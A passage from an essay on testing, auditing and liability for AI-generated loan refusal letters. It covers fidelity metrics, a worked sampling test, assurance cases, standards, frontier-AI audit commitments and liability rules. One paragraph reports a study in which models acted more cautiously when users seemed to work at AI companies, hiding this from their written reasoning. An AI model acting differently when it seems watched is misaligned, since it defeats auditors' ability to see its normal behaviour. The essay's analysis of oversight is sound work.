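| Name an accountable officer | Problems that no one has to fix | Part of a senior manager's time | The 2011 US bank guidance, which gave each model an owner | The officer may take the blame without having the power to stop the model |
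| Offer human review | Mistakes about one person | 500 hours a year, if 5% of applicants ask and each review takes 30 minutes | The GDPR, for many automated decisions | The reviewer may simply follow the score |

The version record should come first, because a lender that can't tell which version of the model made a decision can't check whether the letter explaining that decision is accurate. Naming a responsible officer costs the least, but it achieves little unless that person can switch the model off without the sales department's approval.

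Human review is harder to do well than to offer. A reviewer who sees the score before the file will probably agree with it, so the lender should show the file first. It should also publish how often reviewers change the result. If they change none of 1,000 refusals, the review is probably a formality.

### Fidelity figures and their range

An operator could also publish a single figure for how closely its explanations match its model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows why such a figure means little without the range of cases it covers. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule and a region, which is the group of similar cases where the rule should hold. The error for one applicant is the share of people in that region for whom the rule and the model disagree.

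A lender could get a perfect result by shrinking the region until it contains only the applicant. The rule "you were refused" would then never be wrong, but it would tell the applicant nothing new. If the lender makes the region cover everybody, the simple rule has to match the whole model, which it will usually fail to do.

An average error can also hide explanations that are completely wrong. Suppose Lender X's explanations are perfect for 95% of applicants and completely wrong for the other 5%, while each of Lender Y's explanations is wrong about 5% of nearby cases. Both lenders can report an average error of 5%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore set a tolerance and count the explanations whose error exceeds it. With a tolerance of 10%, 5% of Lender X's explanations fail and none of Lender Y's do.

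To report fidelity honestly, a lender would state the region, the tolerance and the share of explanations that fail. It can easily calculate that share because it can run its own model as often as it likes. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard a low error as necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can match the model closely and still mislead. Their definition also doesn't fit SHAP, which produces neither a rule nor a region. A lender that sends SHAP lists needs a different test, such as changing the listed factors and rerunning the model.

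### When equally good models disagree

Two equally accurate models, such as Models C and D, can disagree about an applicant. Testing a letter against the deployed model can't show whether the lender had a good reason to choose that model over the other. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes reducing such disagreements before deployment.

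Their most effective method takes the two models that disagree most, finds the cases where they differ, and checks which one did worse on cases with known outcomes. It then corrects the worse model and repeats with the next pair. In their experiments, this often brought disagreement close to zero while accuracy stayed competitive. The developers can then train one interpretable model to imitate the result.

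A duty to do this would make refusals less arbitrary, but it would not make all of them right. The method can't correct an error that all the models share, because they don't disagree about it. Haghighat and colleagues also include an optional step that relabels outliers, people whose outcomes contradict what the good models predict. In lending, an outlier could be someone who repaid although nearly every model predicted a default. Relabelling that person as a defaulter would make the models agree by removing evidence that they were wrong. A lender that uses this step should at least keep the original outcomes and look for a pattern among them.

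### Testing 3,000 refusal letters

A lender wants to know how often its refusal letters seriously mislead people. It sent 10,000 letters for personal loans between January and June 2026, all based on version 4.2 of its model with an approval limit of 25%. It draws 3,000 of them at random.

For each letter, a program replaces one factor at a time with a typical value for approved applicants and reruns version 4.2. An employee then compares the results with the letter. Before drawing the sample, the lender wrote down what would count as a serious contradiction:

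- improving a factor named in the letter would have raised the applicant's risk score
- changing one unnamed factor would have led to approval, while changing any single named factor would not

The employees find no serious contradictions in the 3,000 letters they check, but the other 7,000 may contain some. By the same calculation as for the error rate that Pieces advertised, the chance of a clean sample of 3,000 is about 5% if the true rate is 0.1%, and lower if the true rate is higher. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound, which can be estimated by dividing three by the number of cases (3 / 3,000 = 0.1%). A clean sample is thus compatible with about ten seriously misleading letters in the half-year.

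The bound depends on how carefully the lender ran the test. If employees notice only half of the contradictions, the bound doubles to 0.2%. If the lender draws ten samples and reports only the best, it has about a 40% chance of reporting one with no contradictions even when the true rate is 0.1%. It should therefore publish every test it runs. Finding one contradiction would raise the bound only to about 0.16%.

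The lender also learns much less about small groups from the sample. If only 60 of the 3,000 applicants had less than a year of credit history, the upper bound for them is 3 / 60, or 5%. The lender can't apply the 0.1% figure to these applicants just because they were in the sample.

For people who weren't in the sample at all, the test gives no bound. In July the lender starts offering loans to recent immigrants, who soon make up 10% of its refusals. If 4% of their letters contain a serious contradiction, they alone bring the overall rate to

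0.1 × 4% = 0.4%

That is four times the published bound, although the lender made no mistake in its test.

At ten minutes a letter, checking the sample takes 500 hours, or £20,000 if staff time costs £40 an hour. The program can do most of the comparison by itself, so the lender should use it to check every letter before sending. Alice would then get a letter the lender had checked against her own application, which is worth more to her than a statistic about other people. Staff would still need to examine a sample, because a program can't easily tell whether a letter's wording would mislead an ordinary reader.

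### A statement the lender could sign

The lender could honestly publish this:

> We checked 3,000 refusal letters, drawn at random from the 10,000 we sent for personal loans between 1 January and 30 June 2026. Version 4.2 of our model made these decisions, with an approval limit of 25%, and we reran it changing one factor at a time. We found no letter in which improving a named factor would have made the applicant look riskier, or in which changing a single unnamed factor would have led to approval when changing any single named factor would not have. At 95% confidence, fewer than about 1 in 1,000 letters of this kind have either problem. We did not test whether the refusals were right or fair. We know much less about applicants with under one year of credit history, because only 60 were in the sample. This statement does not cover other loans or new groups of customers, and it expires if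 we change the model or the limit. If you think your letter is wrong, you can write to our head of credit, who is responsible for this statement and can suspend the model.

The lender doesn't claim that its explanations are "accurate" or that its model is "explainable", because the test supports neither claim. It also commits to withdrawing the statement when the model changes. Many companies would find that inconvenient, but without this commitment a reader could easily rely on results for a model that no longer exists.

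Most applicants probably won't read four paragraphs of testing results, which is the main objection to publishing them, and the lender should not put them in the refusal letter. But journalists, consumer groups and supervisors would read them, and could ask why a competitor hadn't published anything similar.

### Assurance cases

One test supports only one claim, so engineers in aviation and nuclear power combine many tests into a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. An assurance case applies the same structure to any property, such as the accuracy of explanations.

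The structure consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and an argument explains why the evidence supports it. The lender's main claim might be that letters based on version 4.2 rarely mislead applicants about the reasons for their refusal. It could break this down as follows:

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each letter describes the version that made the decision | Another version may have used different factors | A log with a version number for every decision and letter |
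| The named reasons match the model's behaviour | Applicants may act on these reasons | The test of 3,000 letters |
| The lender will notice if this changes | The test covers only past letters | Checks of 250 new letters a month, and a comparison of new applicants with the sample |
| People can get a wrong letter corrected | The test can't rule out every error | Complaint records, including how often reviewers changed the result |

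Setting out the argument like this makes its weak points easier to find. For example, if a month's check of 250 letters finds nothing, the upper bound is still 1.2%, so the lender would need a year of clean checks to reach 0.1% again. A sudden problem that affects 0.5% of letters would have a 29% chance of getting past the first month's check.

Lee and colleagues explain why this method is hard to apply to AI. Developers of a large AI model discover many of its abilities only after training it, whereas developers of an aircraft control system work from a detailed specification. Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, so the best available argument is that the system does no worse than the people or software it replaces. An operator that builds on another company's model also can't keep that model fixed, because the supplier may update it without notice.

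The last problem is the most serious for a lender that uses a supplier's language model to read loan applications, because the lender's evidence about the model may stop applying overnight. The lender could ask for a fixed version in its contract, or repeat a small set of tests every day and stop using the model if the answers change. Lee and colleagues suggest a registry of validated versions of a safety case so that regulators could trace the changes.

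A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A lender that sets out to show that its letters are fine could easily make the same mistake. It should pay someone outside the credit team to look for letters that disprove the claim, and include the findings in the safety case.

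### What current standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, an organisation has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep documentation, monitor its systems and correct problems. The standard's controls include technical documentation, event logs and information for users. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

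An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, not the model. A certified lender could have a careful procedure for reviewing its refusal letters and still send misleading ones, because the standard sets no minimum fidelity or required sample size. The standard is still useful because it requires the lender to assign the work to someone and keep records, which provide some of the evidence needed for an assurance case.

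*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for systems to give reasons that their intended readers can understand. Under its "explanation accuracy" principle, those reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. NIST separates this from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can make a correct decision for reasons other than those it gives.

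The remaining principle, "knowledge limits", is the most relevant to behaviour that nobody has tested. A system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when confidence in its output is sufficiently high. A lender could apply this by sending applicants who are unlike anyone in its training data to a loan officer instead of scoring them. That would have protected the recent immigrants better than any explanation, but the lender may make these applicants wait longer or turn them away.

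NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) also recommends that organisations record a system's knowledge limits and how people will oversee its output, and that they explain, validate and document the model. In 2025 NIST began drafting a proposed standard for documenting AI models and datasets. All of this work is voluntary. Neither the principles nor the framework sets a pass mark, so a lender can't honestly claim to meet the explanation accuracy principle without stating its own test and result.

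### Independent audit of the deployed model

The lender designed the 3,000-letter test, ran it and reported the result. To verify that result, an outsider needs access to the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor who sees only decisions and their explanations may need an impractically large number of both.

These explanations are hard to verify because each may cover only a tiny share of people. Suppose a lender's explanation covers applicants who fall in the same half of the population as the person receiving it on each of 20 unrelated features. The share who match on all 20 is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, so an auditor would have to collect around a million decisions to expect to find even one other person the explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users, even when a charity coordinates them, can't verify explanations of this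 kind, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

An operator can give an auditor access to a model without handing over the source code. *XAudit* (2022) examines how an auditor can test a confidential model by sending it chosen cases and studying the answers and explanations. Counterfactual explanations were extremely helpful for auditing linear models. That result is more optimistic partly because linear models are much simpler and the auditor can choose the cases. For a complex credit model, a reasonable compromise is to let the auditor run unlimited tests on the lender's own computers, under a confidentiality agreement, without taking a copy of the model.

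In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, auditors use more non-public information and examine the company more broadly. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, but also more experience of it than most people.

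Much of the proposal would suit lenders too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because someone who tests one component may wrongly conclude that the whole system is safe. An auditor who tests only a lender's scoring model would miss the faulty drop-down menu alleged in the Earnest case. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to be "living assessments, not stale PDFs", with every finding stating its assumptions and lapsing automatically when an important one fails.

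Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the one that oversees US financial auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards.

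Audits can also fail for more ordinary reasons. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* describes a wave of new US proposals, from state and federal bills to industry plans, which could repeat that mistake. Diakopoulos points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that an audit only produces information for others to act on. If an auditor reports that 2% of a lender's letters are false and no regulator reads the report, the applicants are no better off.

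### The White House accord

The largest AI companies have now promised to hire outside auditors. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page document sets out four layers of control for frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
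- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The accord contained no dates, but the administration and the companies agreed some on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board oversight is softer, because the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the same January date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI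 task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments are also voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce them.

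The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is easy to confirm from the accord's brief terms.

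Under the accord, a good auditor could still check whether the version in a system card is the one customers use, whether a probe for dangerous requests works on long conversations, and whether staff had already reported a problem that the card omits. Outsiders currently can't examine these gaps between a deployed model and its documentation. An operator that builds on one of these models would benefit if the company published the findings, but the accord's terms concern reports to the board.

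The audits will not cover what an operator does with the model. The accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, and risks such as hacking and biological threats, so it excludes a lender's approval limit, business rules and refusal letters. Most credit models are not frontier models either. A lender therefore can't cite OpenAI's audit as evidence that its refusal letters are accurate.

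Even within their scope, auditors may not see a model's normal behaviour. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study in which the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but the behaviour is harder to detect in newer models because their written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user. A lender can reduce this problem by testing its language model with real past applications in their usual format.

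Auditors also need to talk to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. But auditors who work alongside employees every day may become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating auditors would help, although there are already too few qualified people.

### Liability for what testing misses

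Some letters will still mislead applicants despite the tests, monitoring and audits. Lawmakers can make the lender pay for the resulting losses only if it was careless (fault-based liability) or even if it was careful (strict liability). Existing law mostly uses fault-based liability for financial losses and reserves strict liability for cases such as injuries from defective products.

The lender with 20,000 refusals a year shows how the choice affects incentives. At the 0.1% upper bound, it sends about 20 misleading letters a year. If each costs the recipient £400, as Alice's did, the total loss is £8,000. If the lender had skipped its tests and let the rate reach 5%, 1,000 people would have lost a total of £400,000.

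In theory, either rule gives the lender a reason to spend £20,000 on testing. Under fault-based liability, a court would find it careless to skip a test that could prevent so much harm. In practice, an applicant alleging fault would have to discover the error and then show which test the lender should have run. Under strict liability, nobody has to reconstruct the lender's decisions about testing. This also protects trade secrets better, because the court needs to know only whether the letter was false and how much the applicant lost as a result.

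Strict liability also affects whether a company uses a risky model at all, as the legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980. Suppose the lender's complex model earns it £5,000 a year more than a simple scorecard whose letters are always right. Under a fault-based rule, the careful lender keeps the complex model and the applicants bear the £8,000 loss. Under strict liability, the lender must pay for that loss, which leaves it £3,000 worse off than with the scorecard, so it goes back to the scorecard.

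Whether that is a good result depends on who else benefits from the complex model. If it also approves 300 reliable borrowers whom the scorecard would refuse, and each is £100 better off, they gain £30,000. The complex model is then worth £27,000 more to everyone combined, but under strict liability the lender still has reason to drop it. This is the best argument against strict liability, and it applies whenever a company pays for all of a model's harm but receives only part of its benefit.

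The danger is much greater if lenders must pay for every wrongful refusal. Any lending method refuses some people who would have repaid, and no test can identify them individually. A lender facing that liability might leave the market or stop accepting applications from groups that are hard to assess. Liability for false reasons is narrower, because the lender can reduce it by testing its letters, naming more factors or choosing a simpler model.

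Another weakness of strict liability alone is that a lender that owes £400 for every misleading letter it finds has a reason not to look. Most applicants will never find the error themselves. Fault-based duties to test and monitor are therefore still necessary, with penalties for failing to look that exceed the cost of compensating the people affected.

Small lenders would find the fixed costs harder to bear. A £20,000 test costs £1 per refusal for a lender with 20,000 refusals and £40 for one with 500. But the small lender can check all 500 letters for about £3,300, instead of a sample of 3,000, and will then know the result for every applicant. Full independent audits are harder to scale down, and Desai warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller companies. Several small lenders with the same model could share an auditor, as long as each tests the model with its own limits and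 customers.

Insurance would spread the remaining cost and ensure there is money for compensation if a small lender fails. Insurers might also charge less to lenders that test their letters. But they can't easily price behaviour that nobody has observed. One faulty model can also affect 40 lenders on the same day, which undermines the usual assumption that claims arrive separately. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, so that companies at least know whether they are covered.

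Some critics want a much larger role for liability. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce AI's harms. AI companies already face considerable legal uncertainty. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A clear rule with a fixed payment might discourage useful models less than this uncertainty does, because a company can include a known cost in its price.

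For refusal letters, the better arrangement combines a fault-based duty to test, monitor and keep records with a modest fixed payment whenever a stated reason turns out to be false, even if the lender was careful. Applicants with larger losses could still claim them by proving fault. The lender should pay the fixed sum automatically when its own checks find the error, since few applicants would know to ask. It could recover the money from its supplier if the supplier's software caused the mistake, but the applicant should not have to wait while the two companies argue.
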